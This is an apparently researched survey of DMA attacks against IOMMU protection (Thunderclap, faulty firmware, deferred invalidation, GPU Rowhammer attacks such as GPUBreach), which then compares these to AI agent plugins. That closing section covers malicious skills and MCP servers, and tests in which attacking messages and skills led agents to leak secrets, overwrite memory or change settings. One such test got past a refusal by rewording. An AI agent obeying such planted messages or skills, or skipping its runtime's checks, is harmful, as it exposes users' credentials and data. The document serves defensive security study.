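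Kernel DMA Protection does not cover FireWire, PCMCIA, CardBus or ExpressCard. Tenable's *Enumeration policy for external devices incompatible with Kernel DMA Protection*, a check based on Microsoft's recommended settings for Windows 11 version 25H2, still notes that the blocking rule does not apply to FireWire, PCMCIA or ExpressCard devices. Microsoft gives no reason. Devices behind a PCI bridge share an identity, which could explain the exclusion of CardBus, but an ExpressCard that uses PCI Express does not have that problem. Age is a more likely explanation, since few laptops with either slot were still in production by 2018, and older ones would have needed new firmware. Owners of these laptops have to rely on measures from the previous decade, such as disabling the slot.

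### Linux and its defaults

Linux distributions still left the IOMMU off when Markettos and colleagues surveyed them. The researchers had to turn it on in every Linux system they tested, including a version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux that had passed a formal security certification.

In 2019 Linux developers began to treat external devices differently from internal ones. *Prevent DMA attacks from untrusted devices* (Lu, 2019), a talk by an Intel engineer, lists the changes. Linux marks a device as untrusted if it could carry out a DMA attack, which usually means it connects through an external port such as Thunderbolt. If the computer has any untrusted device, Linux turns on the IOMMU. It uses strict invalidation for the untrusted device and doesn't let it keep its own cache of translations.

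Linux also copies an untrusted device's data through separate "bounce" pages when a buffer would otherwise expose other data on its page. This resembles the shadow buffers of Markuze and colleagues, but Linux still maps and unmaps the pages, so it spends time on both copying and invalidation. Lu wanted to drop strict invalidation for these devices once the copying had improved, and noted that unnecessary copying was a problem for some drivers. The copying code was originally part of Intel's IOMMU driver. Murphy and Lu (2020), in *iommu*, added it to the layer that different makers' IOMMUs share.

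Linux treats internal devices as trusted and still favours speed for them. Google's copy of the Linux source postpones invalidation by default on x86 computers and IBM mainframes, and uses strict invalidation by default elsewhere. A third setting, in the copy kept by ISCAS, a Chinese software institute, gives trusted devices "unrestricted access to memory with minimal performance overhead". Whoever builds or starts the kernel can choose among the three.

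Whether the IOMMU is on varies too. An answer on a privacy forum, *How to properly enable IOMMU on Linux?*, explains that Linux turns on AMD's automatically but needs a startup option for Intel's, though a distributor can build the kernel with Intel's already on. Speed remains a concern. The manual *Kernel parameters* describes an option that stops Intel's secure startup software from forcing the IOMMU on, because the IOMMU can slow devices such as 40-gigabit network cards. The manual warns that using this option leaves the system open to DMA attacks.

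Linux relies largely on the firmware to identify external ports, and firmware on laptops from the ExpressCard years is unlikely to identify the card slot as one. Linux would then treat a stranger's card like a part that the manufacturer had soldered in, even if the owner had turned on the laptop's IOMMU.

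## How protection failed with an IOMMU present, 2016 to 2026

The DMA attack tools of the mid-2010s searched memory for something to steal or change, and they stopped working once an operating system turned on the IOMMU. Researchers have since published attacks that succeed on computers with an IOMMU, and most of them work even when the IOMMU translates addresses correctly.

These failures fall into three classes. In the first, protection is absent although the system reports it as on. In the second, the IOMMU is working, but the permissions it enforces are too broad or last too long. In the third, a device stays within reasonable permissions but writes data that misleads trusted software, such as its driver. A fix for one class usually does little for the others.

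### Protection missing at start-up

The IOMMU is off when a computer starts, and it stays off while the firmware finds and sets up the devices and the operating system loads. The operating system then writes the IOMMU's tables and turns it on. On many computers, the firmware let devices use DMA until then, mainly for compatibility with older systems.

Several attacks used the gap. Markettos and colleagues describe one by Wojtczuk that changed the firmware's description of the hardware, so that the operating system treated the computer as having no IOMMU. In papers from 2016 and 2018, Morgan and colleagues showed that Linux wrote the IOMMU's tables into ordinary memory shortly before turning the IOMMU on, while devices could still write to that memory. If a malicious device changed the tables in time, the IOMMU would then let it reach all of memory.

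Morgan and colleagues demonstrated this on a Dell desktop with a device built from an FPGA. After the computer started, the device altered the running kernel to let an ordinary program gain administrator privileges. The IOMMU was on and correctly applying the tables it had. The attacker needed to know the exact hardware and kernel version, which would be hard to learn for a customised machine but easy in a company that buys hundreds of identical ones.

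They proposed that firmware should block DMA from devices until the operating system is ready for it. Linux could also have kept the tables in memory that Intel's hardware can shield from devices, but this would not have been enough alone, because a device could still have changed the firmware or the kernel earlier in the start-up. Markettos and colleagues reported that by 2019 Apple had blocked start-up attacks of this kind, and that Microsoft and its partners had recently done the same.

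Microsoft's solution depends on every manufacturer's firmware being correct. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025), published in December as note VU#382314, describes motherboards whose firmware indicated that DMA protection was active but failed to initialise the IOMMU properly. Someone with physical access and a malicious PCI Express card could read or change memory before the operating system's defences loaded, and could insert code that would run during start-up.

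Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the video game company Riot Games discovered the problem. It affected boards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI. Each manufacturer's fault has its own number in the public register of vulnerabilities, which suggests four similar mistakes rather than a single mistake in shared code. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to motherboard makers, said the problem was not in its code.

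The remedy was a firmware update. GIGABYTE, which rated the fault as medium severity, released updates for boards with Intel and AMD processors. ASUS told owners to install the update and select "Enable with Full Protection" in the firmware's settings, so owners who only installed the update might not have been fully protected. The extent of the problem remained unclear because 14 of the 24 companies that CERT Coordination Center lists, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, still had the status "unknown" in the revision of 22 December 2025.

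Owners were unlikely to notice the fault. Microsoft requires firmware to record in the computer's security chip when someone has turned the protection off, but firmware that wrongly treats the protection as on would not make that record.

### Thunderclap's network card

Markettos and colleagues studied what a device could do once the IOMMU was on and the operating system had booted. Earlier attack devices had only issued reads and writes. If each device has its own IOMMU table, such a device can't reach any memory, because no driver has mapped any for it. But a device that behaves like a real product gets a driver, which gives it access to memory.

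The researchers therefore built Thunderclap, an FPGA board with an Arm processor. On it they ran a software model of an Intel network card, taken from QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers. The model sent and received ordinary network traffic, so operating systems treated it as a functioning card. Additional code inspected and altered whatever memory the card could reach. The researchers also designed, but did not fully engineer, versions that looked like a docking station, a projector and a charger.

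They tested nine computers, connecting the device to four through Thunderbolt and to five through internal slots. Windows was easier to attack than the other systems and did not require the emulation, because the versions they tested left all or nearly all of memory open to the device.

On macOS, the shared table alone exposed private network traffic. The researchers sent data over an encrypted VPN (virtual private network) connection through a Mac's built-in network card, then plugged in Thunderclap. Their device could read the data unencrypted because macOS encrypted and decrypted traffic in memory it had mapped for every device.

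The researchers also gained full control of a Mac. macOS holds each packet in a record that can include the address of a routine for the kernel to run when it releases the packet. This record shared a page with packet data, so the device could replace the address and make the kernel run a routine of the attacker's choice. The researchers used this to open a terminal with administrator privileges. macOS loads its kernel at a random position to make such attacks harder, but other drivers had left a kernel address in memory that every device could read, which let them work out the position.

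FreeBSD has separate tables for each device, but its packet records resemble those of macOS, so the device could make the same kind of change using only the pages mapped for its own packets.

This attack failed on Linux, which keeps the addresses of such routines on a different page from the packet data. The researchers could not tell whether the Linux developers had intended this as a defence. But the buffers for incoming packets took up only half a page, and Linux used the other half for unrelated kernel data. On one test machine, that data included a table of the routines that rewrite network addresses, and the card could have changed this table to redirect traffic.

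Their other Linux attack prolonged the card's access. Thunderclap sometimes withheld its report that it had finished sending a packet, so Linux kept the mappings in place, as it would for a slow card. Meanwhile the kernel reused other parts of the same pages, and the card could read unencrypted VPN traffic and messages between programs on the computer. Strict invalidation would not have prevented this, because Linux had no reason to remove the mappings.

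### How the vendors responded

Markettos and colleagues began reporting their findings to vendors in 2016. Apple's fix, in macOS 10.12.4, disguises the addresses of the routines using a secret value that devices cannot read. Apple also moved some of the settings that the attack had changed, so that devices could no longer reach them. The researchers could no longer take control of the kernel this way, though they could still crash it, and other data in the packet records remained exposed. They thought Linux's separate page was the better design and supposed that Apple had found restructuring its network code too invasive.

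Using a debugging tool, the researchers showed that Windows also stored a routine's address in memory that a network card could access. Better use of the IOMMU alone would not have removed this weakness. Microsoft confirmed that data sharing a page with a buffer would remain a concern even with Kernel DMA Protection, and said it would investigate for later releases.

The Linux security team accepted that the attacks were its concern but said they were hard to solve in general because Linux is used in so many environments. For the time being, Linux's main defence was to control which devices it accepted. Intel cited the researchers' disclosure in its changes for external devices. The FreeBSD Project said its security team did not then handle threats from malicious devices, but it was concerned and asked for the paper. One laptop manufacturer said it would want to know how to address the attacks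 before adding Thunderbolt to its products.

Markettos and colleagues made three recommendations:

- Give each device only the data it needs, with the most restrictive permissions possible.
- Remove a mapping completely before the computer processes or reuses the memory.
- Give every device its own I/O virtual addresses, so that a malicious device cannot interfere with the others.

Separate addresses for each device are the easiest of these to adopt, because they take only small changes to the IOMMU's driver and have little effect on speed. Exposing only the necessary data is much harder, because developers would have to redesign packet records and similar structures throughout the kernel. A partial version, which keeps buffers for devices and sensitive kernel data in different areas of memory, would have few drawbacks. It would have protected the routine addresses that Thunderclap found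 exposed on Linux, but not those that macOS and FreeBSD stored in the packet records themselves.

Most research on speeding up these protections had focused on network cards. To see whether this work would suit other devices, Markettos and colleagues recorded the memory addresses that a network card, a disk controller and a graphics card used on a computer with 16 GiB of memory. Their workloads included a database, the compilation of the Linux kernel and the video game *Final Fantasy XV*. The network card kept reusing a fairly small area of memory. The disk controller moved much larger blocks, and the graphics card used many small blocks spread widely across memory. An IOTLB may hold only 64 translations, so mapping each of a graphics card's blocks separately could slow the card badly. The researchers concluded that no general solution protected a computer from malicious devices without a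 significant loss of speed.

### Reading a disk's data through an old translation

Postponed invalidation had been a known risk for years. In *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* (2024), Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues presented what they believed was the first working attack to be published. They used an emulated computer running Linux, with a malicious network card and an ordinary disk that each had their own table.

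The attack depends on Linux reusing memory quickly. After the network card finishes with a buffer, Linux may give the same physical memory to the disk before clearing the old translation from the IOTLB. The network card can then use its old I/O virtual address to reach data from the disk.

The researchers filled the disk with a recognisable value and ran network and disk traffic together. The malicious card tried addresses it had recently used and repeatedly found the value from the disk. Some of this data came through old translations. The rest came from pages that happened to hold both devices' buffers, which strict invalidation does not prevent.

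The attack is less certain to work on a real computer. The emulated IOTLB held 1,024 translations, and a real one may hold as few as 32, so it could drop an old translation sooner. Rajapaksha and colleagues point out that a device could keep a translation in the IOTLB by using it regularly. They left testing on real hardware for later work.

In tests on real servers with a 200-gigabit network link, throughput was 197.7 gigabits per second with postponed invalidation, almost the same as with no IOMMU, and 140.4 with strict invalidation, a loss of 29%. Newer processors had not reduced the number of cycles an invalidation takes, which averaged about 2,500 on an Intel server and about 7,000 on an AMD one.

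Their proposed fix adds one bit to each IOTLB entry. When the kernel removes a mapping, it immediately has the IOMMU mark the cached translation as unusable. The IOMMU then rejects any request that depends on that translation, so the slow work of clearing the cache can be done later. To protect the rest of the page, they combined this with Linux's existing bounce pages. The table gives the speeds they measured on an emulated computer.

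| Arrangement | Blocks old translations | Protects the rest of the page | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No IOMMU | No | No | 5.52 |
| Postponed invalidation | No | No | 4.73 |
| Strict invalidation | Yes | No | 3.51 |
| Marking translations unusable | Yes | No | 3.95 |
| Strict invalidation with bounce pages | Yes | Yes | 3.47 |
| Marking with bounce pages | Yes | Yes | 3.82 |

Combining marking with bounce pages stopped all the observed leaks. It was 10% faster than strict invalidation with bounce pages but 19% slower than postponed invalidation. These speeds come from an emulated network card, so they are better evidence of how the methods rank than of the exact differences in speed. The hardware requirement is a larger obstacle, because the repair changes the IOMMU's circuits and existing computers cannot get it through an update.

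None of these arrangements deals with timing. A request finishes sooner when its translation is already in the IOTLB, a cache that devices may share. A device that times its own requests may therefore be able to infer something about another device's activity, even though it cannot read that device's data.

### Accepting a device's own description

A PCI Express device reports to the computer its manufacturer and model, the resources it needs and the optional features it supports. The operating system chooses a driver based on this description, which it has no independent way to check. Markettos and colleagues call operating systems "entirely credulous" of such claims.

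A malicious device can therefore choose which driver it uses, and an attacker would choose the weakest. The device can also get past lists of approved products. macOS refused to start drivers for unrecognised PCI Express devices connected through Thunderbolt, so the researchers gave Thunderclap the identity of a network card that Apple had used in an early Mac Pro.

Asking the user for permission did not help much either. Windows displayed the name of a new Thunderbolt device and asked whether to allow it, but the name described the Thunderbolt connection, not the PCI Express device behind it. Windows also did not explain that approval gave access to memory. An attacker could replace the circuit board inside an approved docking station with a malicious one, and Windows would not ask again.

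On Linux, a device could bypass the IOMMU entirely by misreporting its features. Some PCI Express devices translate addresses themselves and cache the results, which can make them faster. They mark their requests as already translated, and the IOMMU lets those requests through unchecked. Linux enabled this feature for any device that reported support for it. Thunderclap reported support and gained unrestricted access to memory, where before it had none. Of the nine test machines, only a server and a Dell laptop supported the feature. Intel later changed Linux to turn the feature off for devices connected through Thunderbolt.

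Running drivers have a similar weakness in what they accept from a device. Markettos and colleagues compare the connection between a driver and its device with the system calls that ordinary programs use to make requests to the kernel. Programmers have spent decades hardening system calls against hostile programs, but they wrote drivers for hardware they trusted. The IOMMU can confine a device to its buffers, but the driver still has to read what the device writes there.

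An attack on iPhones had used this route before the Thunderclap paper appeared. In 2017 a researcher named Beniamini took control of phones' Wi-Fi chips by radio. The Android phones tested were not using the IOMMU, so the chip could attack the main system's memory directly. Apple's iPhones did use one, but according to Markettos and colleagues, Beniamini exploited the code that handled the chip's list of buffers to make the operating system change the IOMMU's mappings.

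### GPUBreach and the graphics driver

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took full control of a computer by running an ordinary program on its graphics card (GPU). They presented the work in May 2026 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. The attacker needs no special hardware or administrator privileges, only permission to run programs on the GPU, which many people have on shared servers.

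The attack starts with Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. A chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge, and very frequent access to one row can disturb the charge in the rows beside it, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. A GPU keeps its own page tables in its own memory. The attacking program changed bits in these tables and so gained access to all of the GPU's memory.

The attack was already serious before it reached the rest of the computer. In 1,000 trials, the researchers recovered another program's secret encryption key 44 times. They also cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1% by changing a single instruction in a mathematical library.

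The program could now also direct the GPU's DMA. The researchers assumed that the IOMMU was on, which limited the GPU to the buffers that its driver had mapped. Those buffers carry messages from the GPU's management hardware, and the driver used values in them, such as lengths and list positions, without checking them. A false value made the driver write outside its own buffer, into kernel memory that the GPU could not reach directly. The attacker used this to gain root, the account with full control of the system.

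The IOMMU worked correctly throughout, but the driver was a confused deputy: data from the GPU could cause it to misuse its own privileges. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places in NVIDIA's driver that used such data without checking it.

The researchers carried out the full attack on one GPU model, the RTX A6000. On two other GPUs, they tested the driver flaws with simulated bit changes, because they had not observed real ones there. The attack assumed that ECC (error-correcting code), which detects and repairs small memory errors, was off, and that the attacker could learn certain kernel addresses by other means. The assumption about ECC is realistic, because ECC can slow these GPUs by up to 10%, and the researchers found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

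The IOMMU does stop another attack, GeForge. Like GPUBreach, GeForge uses Rowhammer to change a GPU's page tables, but it takes over the computer by writing directly to main memory. According to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, GeForge works only with the IOMMU disabled, while GPUBreach gets past an active one through bugs in the driver. Accounts differ on a third attack, GDDRHammer. Security Affairs reports that it cannot gain control of the main system, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) state in *GPUThor* that it did so with the IOMMU disabled. Their account is probably more reliable, because they work on GPU Rowhammer themselves and compare the attacks in detail.

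### Repairing the memory or the driver

The GPUBreach researchers reported their attack to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Google, which paid them a $600 reward. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer, which recommends ECC. ECC makes the GPU's memory harder to corrupt but does not change the driver.

ECC stopped GPUBreach, as OSG (2026), a consortium that shares research computing facilities, noted in its security guidance. But ECC was a sufficient defence for only a few months. GPUThor, an attack from the same university group, changed up to 500 times as many bits per gigabyte as the best earlier GPU attack. ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but three wrong bits can look like a single correctable error. The GPU then continues with corrupted data and gives no warning.

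With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect. The undetected error let the researchers repeat the GPUBreach attack and gain root with both ECC and the IOMMU on. The detected errors were less useful because the GPU shut down within 10 milliseconds. That was still enough time to take over the computer with the IOMMU off, but the researchers considered the longer attack through the driver, used when the IOMMU is on, difficult to finish. They note that Ubuntu often has the IOMMU off by default.

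NVIDIA published updated guidance in August 2026. The attack worked on all four GPU models that the researchers describe in most detail, which belong to one older generation, but not on the newer models they tried. Buying newer cards may therefore prevent this route. It would not help if an attacker took control of a GPU another way, such as through altered firmware, because the driver's flaws do not depend on how the attacker gained control.

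Lin, Yan and colleagues proposed a more direct repair, in which the driver would treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. It would copy each message to memory that the GPU cannot reach, then check every length and position before using the message. The copy is necessary because the GPU could change a value in the original after the check. The repair would have blocked GPUBreach's route to root even if the attacker fully controlled the GPU.

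The faster invalidation and bounce pages that Rajapaksha and colleagues tested keep a device out of memory it should not reach. They would not have blocked the GPU's false values, which were in a buffer that the driver expected the GPU to fill. Checks in the driver have the opposite limitation, because they do not stop a device from reading a neighbouring buffer that it can access. Neither repair helps on a motherboard whose firmware never initialised the IOMMU, at least until the operating system takes over.

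Nobody has published a measurement of the overhead of checking all of a GPU's messages. Programmers would also need to put in considerable effort, with dozens of places to correct in a single driver and thousands of drivers in an operating system. Markettos and colleagues doubted that even careful review would make existing drivers resistant to attack, and a malicious device needs only one vulnerable driver.

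## What third-party plugins can reach in AI agents, 2024 to 2026

A plugin's access to a computer depends mainly on where its code runs. A weather plugin, for example, receives a city name from the model, asks one web host for the forecast and returns a line of text. It doesn't need to reach any other host or the user's files, passwords or email, but it may be able to reach all of them, depending on whether it runs inside the agent runtime, as a separate program on the user's computer, or on a remote server.

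### Inside the agent runtime

If the runtime loads the weather plugin into its own process, the two share memory and privileges. The plugin can read the whole context, including the user's earlier messages and the results of other tools. It can also read the keys the runtime uses to pay for the model and sign in to the user's accounts, open any file the user can open, and contact any host.

The plugin can change the runtime too. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) makes this point about safety libraries, which agents load to check tool calls before running them. Such a library shares memory and privileges with the agent's own code, so that code can skip or replace the check without exploiting a bug. A malicious weather plugin would have the same access, so if the runtime normally asks the user to approve each call, the plugin could remove that step.

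Among devices, the plugin is most like a card that shares memory in a slot with no IOMMU. However, the MMU still keeps the plugin out of the kernel and other programs' memory, both of which a CardBus card could reach.

### A separate program on the same computer

If the weather plugin is a local MCP server, it exchanges messages with the runtime and cannot read the runtime's memory. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tools, notes that a tool usually sees the user's request and the results of earlier calls only if the agent passes them to it.

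But the server runs under the user's account, so the kernel lets it open the user's files. Hu and colleagues point out that these often include the agent's saved memory, its reference documents and its credentials, which many agents keep in a plain text file. A server that cannot read a key in the runtime's memory may therefore find the same key on disk, and can then send it to any host on the internet. If the user's account also owns the runtime's program files, the server can alter the runtime, and the change takes effect the next time the runtime starts. A script bundled with a skill usually has the same access, because the runtime starts it under the same account.

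The weather server is like a device behind an IOMMU whose table allows access to too much memory, as in the version of Windows 10 Enterprise that Markettos and colleagues examined. The kernel checks each file the server requests but allows access to nearly all of them.

### A remote server

A remote weather server receives the city name and the network address of the computer that sent the request, and it returns text. It can't open the user's files. Like an ordinary USB device, it can only exchange messages.

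A remote server needs a flaw in the client to reach further, much as a malicious USB stick needs one in the host controller. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes such a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects agents to remote servers. A malicious server could make the user's computer run commands while the client was looking up how to sign in. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developers' systems, and a later version of the package fixed it.

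A weather server's schema could also ask for the user's full address and the reason for the trip, and the model might provide them.

Many remote plugins need far more authority than a weather service. An email plugin, for example, has to read the mailbox wherever its code runs. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, collected ten real MCP servers and counted 122 tools that used sensitive privileges, such as control of cloud systems, databases and personal data. Running such a plugin remotely protects the files on the laptop but not the data the plugin manages elsewhere.

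The table shows what the weather plugin can reach if there is no software sandbox around it and the client has no exploitable flaw.

| | Inside the runtime | Separate local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| City name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rest of the context | Yes | What the model passes or the runtime saves to disk | What the model passes |
| Keys in the runtime's memory | Yes | No | No |
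| User's files, including stored keys | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any web host, from the user's computer | Yes | Yes | No |
| The runtime's own checks | Yes, while it runs | Only by changing its files | No |
| Comparable device | Memory-sharing card, no IOMMU | Device behind an IOMMU with a broad table | Message-passing USB device |

### The MMU already separates programs

A local plugin does not reach memory the way an expansion card did. The card was dangerous because its transfers bypassed the MMU. A local MCP server is an ordinary program, and the MMU checks every access it makes to memory. One could therefore object to the comparison on the grounds that the IOMMU solved a problem plugins do not have.

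The objection is correct about memory, with the minor exception that operating systems let debugging tools read the memory of other programs under the same account, and only some restrict this. But a malicious weather server has little need to read another program's memory, because the user's keys and documents are in files that the server can open. The kernel allows this because it checks whether the user may open the file, and the server runs as the user.

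An IOMMU keeps a separate list for each device of what that device may reach. Local plugins have no equivalent, though they don't need the IOMMU's other function, address translation. The weather server's list would contain one web host, and an accounting plugin's would contain one folder of invoices. On an ordinary desktop system, both plugins can instead reach everything the user can.

Phones come closer to this, because an app must ask for access to the camera or the contacts. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for agents. They give the example of a weather skill, which should not need access to private emails. Each skill would declare the permissions it needs, the user would approve them, and the runtime would enforce them at every call. Pirch and colleagues expect the same weakness as on phones, where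 people tire of permission requests and approve too much.

Any program a person downloads to a desktop computer has largely the same access, and explaining malware doesn't require a theory of expansion cards. But agents make the situation worse because they gather keys to many services in one place, and because the model usually decides when a plugin runs. Some agents can also install new skills themselves. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, adds that a malicious skill acts while the agent is working on the user's task, so theft can look like part of that task. For example, reading a password file can look like a step in setting up a login.

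### No physical access needed

Users download plugins, so a single malicious upload can reach people anywhere, whereas a malicious expansion card could do nothing until someone physically installed it.

According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), the security company AIR showed in June 2026 that a harmless fake skill it had published could pass scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents.

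Real attackers have used a slower method, copying existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published in August 2026, reports research by Zenity Labs on these attacks. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but the number of victims may differ because one person can download a skill many times and some downloads may have come before the malicious code was added. Checking a plugin only at installation misses code added afterward, and Windows's one-time approval of docking stations has the same limitation.

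Users also have little way of knowing whose plugin they are installing, because a plugin, like a PCI Express device, largely supplies its own description. Shen and colleagues note that MCP does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically, so trust depends on its web address or its location on disk.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested how well agents contain malicious skills and messages. They focused mainly on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, handles email, calendars, files and commands, and can install skills from a marketplace. Its code first appeared in November 2025. By May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, and the public register of vulnerabilities had more than 100 entries for it.

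An AI agent can be compared to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, the agent runtime as the kernel, tools as system calls and skills as programs. A kernel can enforce its rules regardless of what the user does because it runs with privileges that the user's programs lack. In many OpenClaw-style agents, however, one application with one set of privileges handles the model's requests, runs the tools and controls access to files. Some of its security rules are only sentences in the model's context, which later text can override.

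The researchers compared OpenClaw with three similar agents. IronClaw is a rewrite focused on security, and Nanobot is designed to have as little code as possible. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container, which restricts what programs can see of the computer. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to the same saved state before every test. A monitor in the virtual machine's kernel recorded whether the attack had achieved its goal, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's messages.

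Five of the 16 attacks began with a malicious skill, and included reading another skill's private log, overwriting the agent's saved memory, and downloading and running more code. The other 11 began with a message from someone who was allowed to talk to the agent, and included attempts to collect credentials or change the agent's settings. The split between skills and messages below comes from the researchers' results for each attack.

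| Agent | Successful skill attacks (of 5) | Successful message attacks (of 11) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| IronClaw | 0 (4 did not apply) | 7 | 7 |
| Nanobot | 4 (1 did not apply) | 3 | 7 |

All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and seven succeeded against IronClaw, but these totals are a poor guide to how well an agent contains plugins. All seven successful attacks on IronClaw came through messages. Of the five skill attacks, four did not apply to IronClaw because of missing features or other constraints, and the only one that tested its defences failed.

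NemoClaw's container blocked four of the five attacks in the group that tested sandboxing, but none of the skill attacks, probably because their targets, such as the agent's memory and other skills' files, were also inside the container. The shared IOMMU table on Intel Macs similarly left devices' buffers exposed to one another.

Two attacks worked on all four agents. One retrieved a secret that another user had given the agent, and the other made the agent send a message to someone who had not contacted it.

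### Default settings, three trials and the choice of model

Pirch and colleagues used the recommended default settings wherever they could, because most people do. Their results are therefore good evidence about a typical installation, but they do not show how secure OpenClaw could be if an expert configured it more strictly, for example by turning on its sandboxing, which is off by default. Pirch and colleagues argue that a system should be secure without expert knowledge, which is a reasonable standard for a product with this many users.

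Nanobot was an exception. Its sandbox is off by default so that the program works the same way on every operating system, but the researchers turned it on, as its documentation recommends. Someone who installs Nanobot with its default settings has less protection than the table suggests.

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the researchers ran each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once. This shows that an attack can work, but not how often. An attack that succeeds on one try in five has a 49% chance of working at least once in three tries (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488), and would then be counted the same as an attack that always works.

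Failed attacks are uncertain evidence for the same reason. An attack that works one time in five would fail all three tries 51% of the time, and the agent would appear to resist it. Even an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three tries about 6% of the time. The number of trials matters less where a sandbox blocked the action, because the sandbox blocks it whatever the model writes.

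The number of attacks that worked on OpenClaw depended heavily on the model. The main tests used Qwen3.5, which anyone can download and run. When the researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with other models, 11 worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. IronClaw's results hardly changed. Seven attacks worked with Qwen3.5 and six with GPT-5.5, one more than on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5.

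Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That is true of IronClaw, but it understates the drop from 16 to five successful attacks on OpenClaw. Because of the cost, they also did not rewrite the OpenClaw attacks to suit the new models, which a real attacker might do. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on IronClaw, a simple rewording overcame a refusal. The five attacks that still worked on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 included three of the five that began with a skill.

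The researchers reported the weaknesses to the developers of all four agents. The results apply to the versions they tested (for OpenClaw, an April 2026 release), and later versions may do better.

### Malicious skills in marketplaces

Attackers were already using skills by the time of these tests. In early February 2026, VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners, announced that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). Some installed programs that steal passwords, and others gave the attacker remote control of the computer. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco in March put the number of malicious skills from one campaign, ClawHavoc, at more than 800, or about 20% of the skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub.

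The newest count, from November 2026, appears in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) and comes from a report by the security company Acronis. It is lower than the March count, but the two companies may have covered different periods and used different rules for what to count, so the problem had not necessarily shrunk.

Broader surveys find a much smaller share. *SKILLLITE* cites a survey of 98,380 skills from public marketplaces that confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious by observing their behaviour. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and identified 82 (0.06%) that concealed a malicious function inside a useful one.

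Much of the gap comes from the size of the marketplaces. If 800 skills were 20% of ClawHub, it held only about 4,000 at the time, and one determined group could fill a fifth of it. The surveys covered far more skills and applied stricter tests, and their figures are minimums. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, says its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. It also counts copies of the same skill separately, which raises its count.

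Most of the known cases use the skill only to deliver ordinary malware. Of the 703 malicious skills from real marketplaces in *MalSkillBench*, 607 (86%) present the malware as a required program that the user or the agent must install first. The 703 come mostly from a few large campaigns, so they are better evidence of what attackers found easy in early 2026 than of everything a skill could do. If the user installs the malware by hand, it runs outside any boundary around the skill, so confining the skill does not contain it.

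### Scanning plugins before installation

Marketplaces can scan plugins before offering them, but attackers adapt. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), part of a series that analysed 35,878 skills, describes skills written to get past the people who check them.

Hu and colleagues tested how well scanners detect malicious code in tools. They used 1,300 small tools that each did one harmful thing, such as sending files to an attacker or encrypting them, and 5,727 real tools with the same harmful functions hidden inside. For comparison, they used 4,846 real tools they assumed were harmless, from 1,147 code repositories.

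None of the six scanners was both sensitive and precise. VirusTotal raised no false alarms but missed almost every malicious tool. Cisco's scanner, which is designed for MCP, wrongly flagged less than 2% of the harmless repositories in each category, but it missed all the small tools for six of the 13 harmful functions.

The researchers also tested a rule that treats a tool as malicious if any of the six scanners flags it. Averaged over the 13 functions, the rule missed about 26% of the small tools and 8% of the real tools with something hidden inside. It flagged about 66% of the harmless repositories. Two of the researchers read 200 of the flagged harmless tools and found nothing explicitly malicious, so most of these alarms were probably false.

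A false alarm rate this high matters more when malicious plugins are rare. Suppose a marketplace had 98,380 skills, 157 of them malicious, as in the survey that *SKILLLITE* cites, and the combined scanners performed as they did on the real tools. They would catch about 145 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 64,500 harmless ones. A reviewer would check roughly 450 flagged skills for each malicious one found. Skills contain more prose and less code than the tools in this test, so the actual numbers would differ.

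VirusTotal failed almost completely in this test, though it had found hundreds of malicious skills in February. This is probably because the February skills delivered ordinary malware, which antivirus scanners recognise well, while Hu and colleagues used newly written code that no scanner had seen before.

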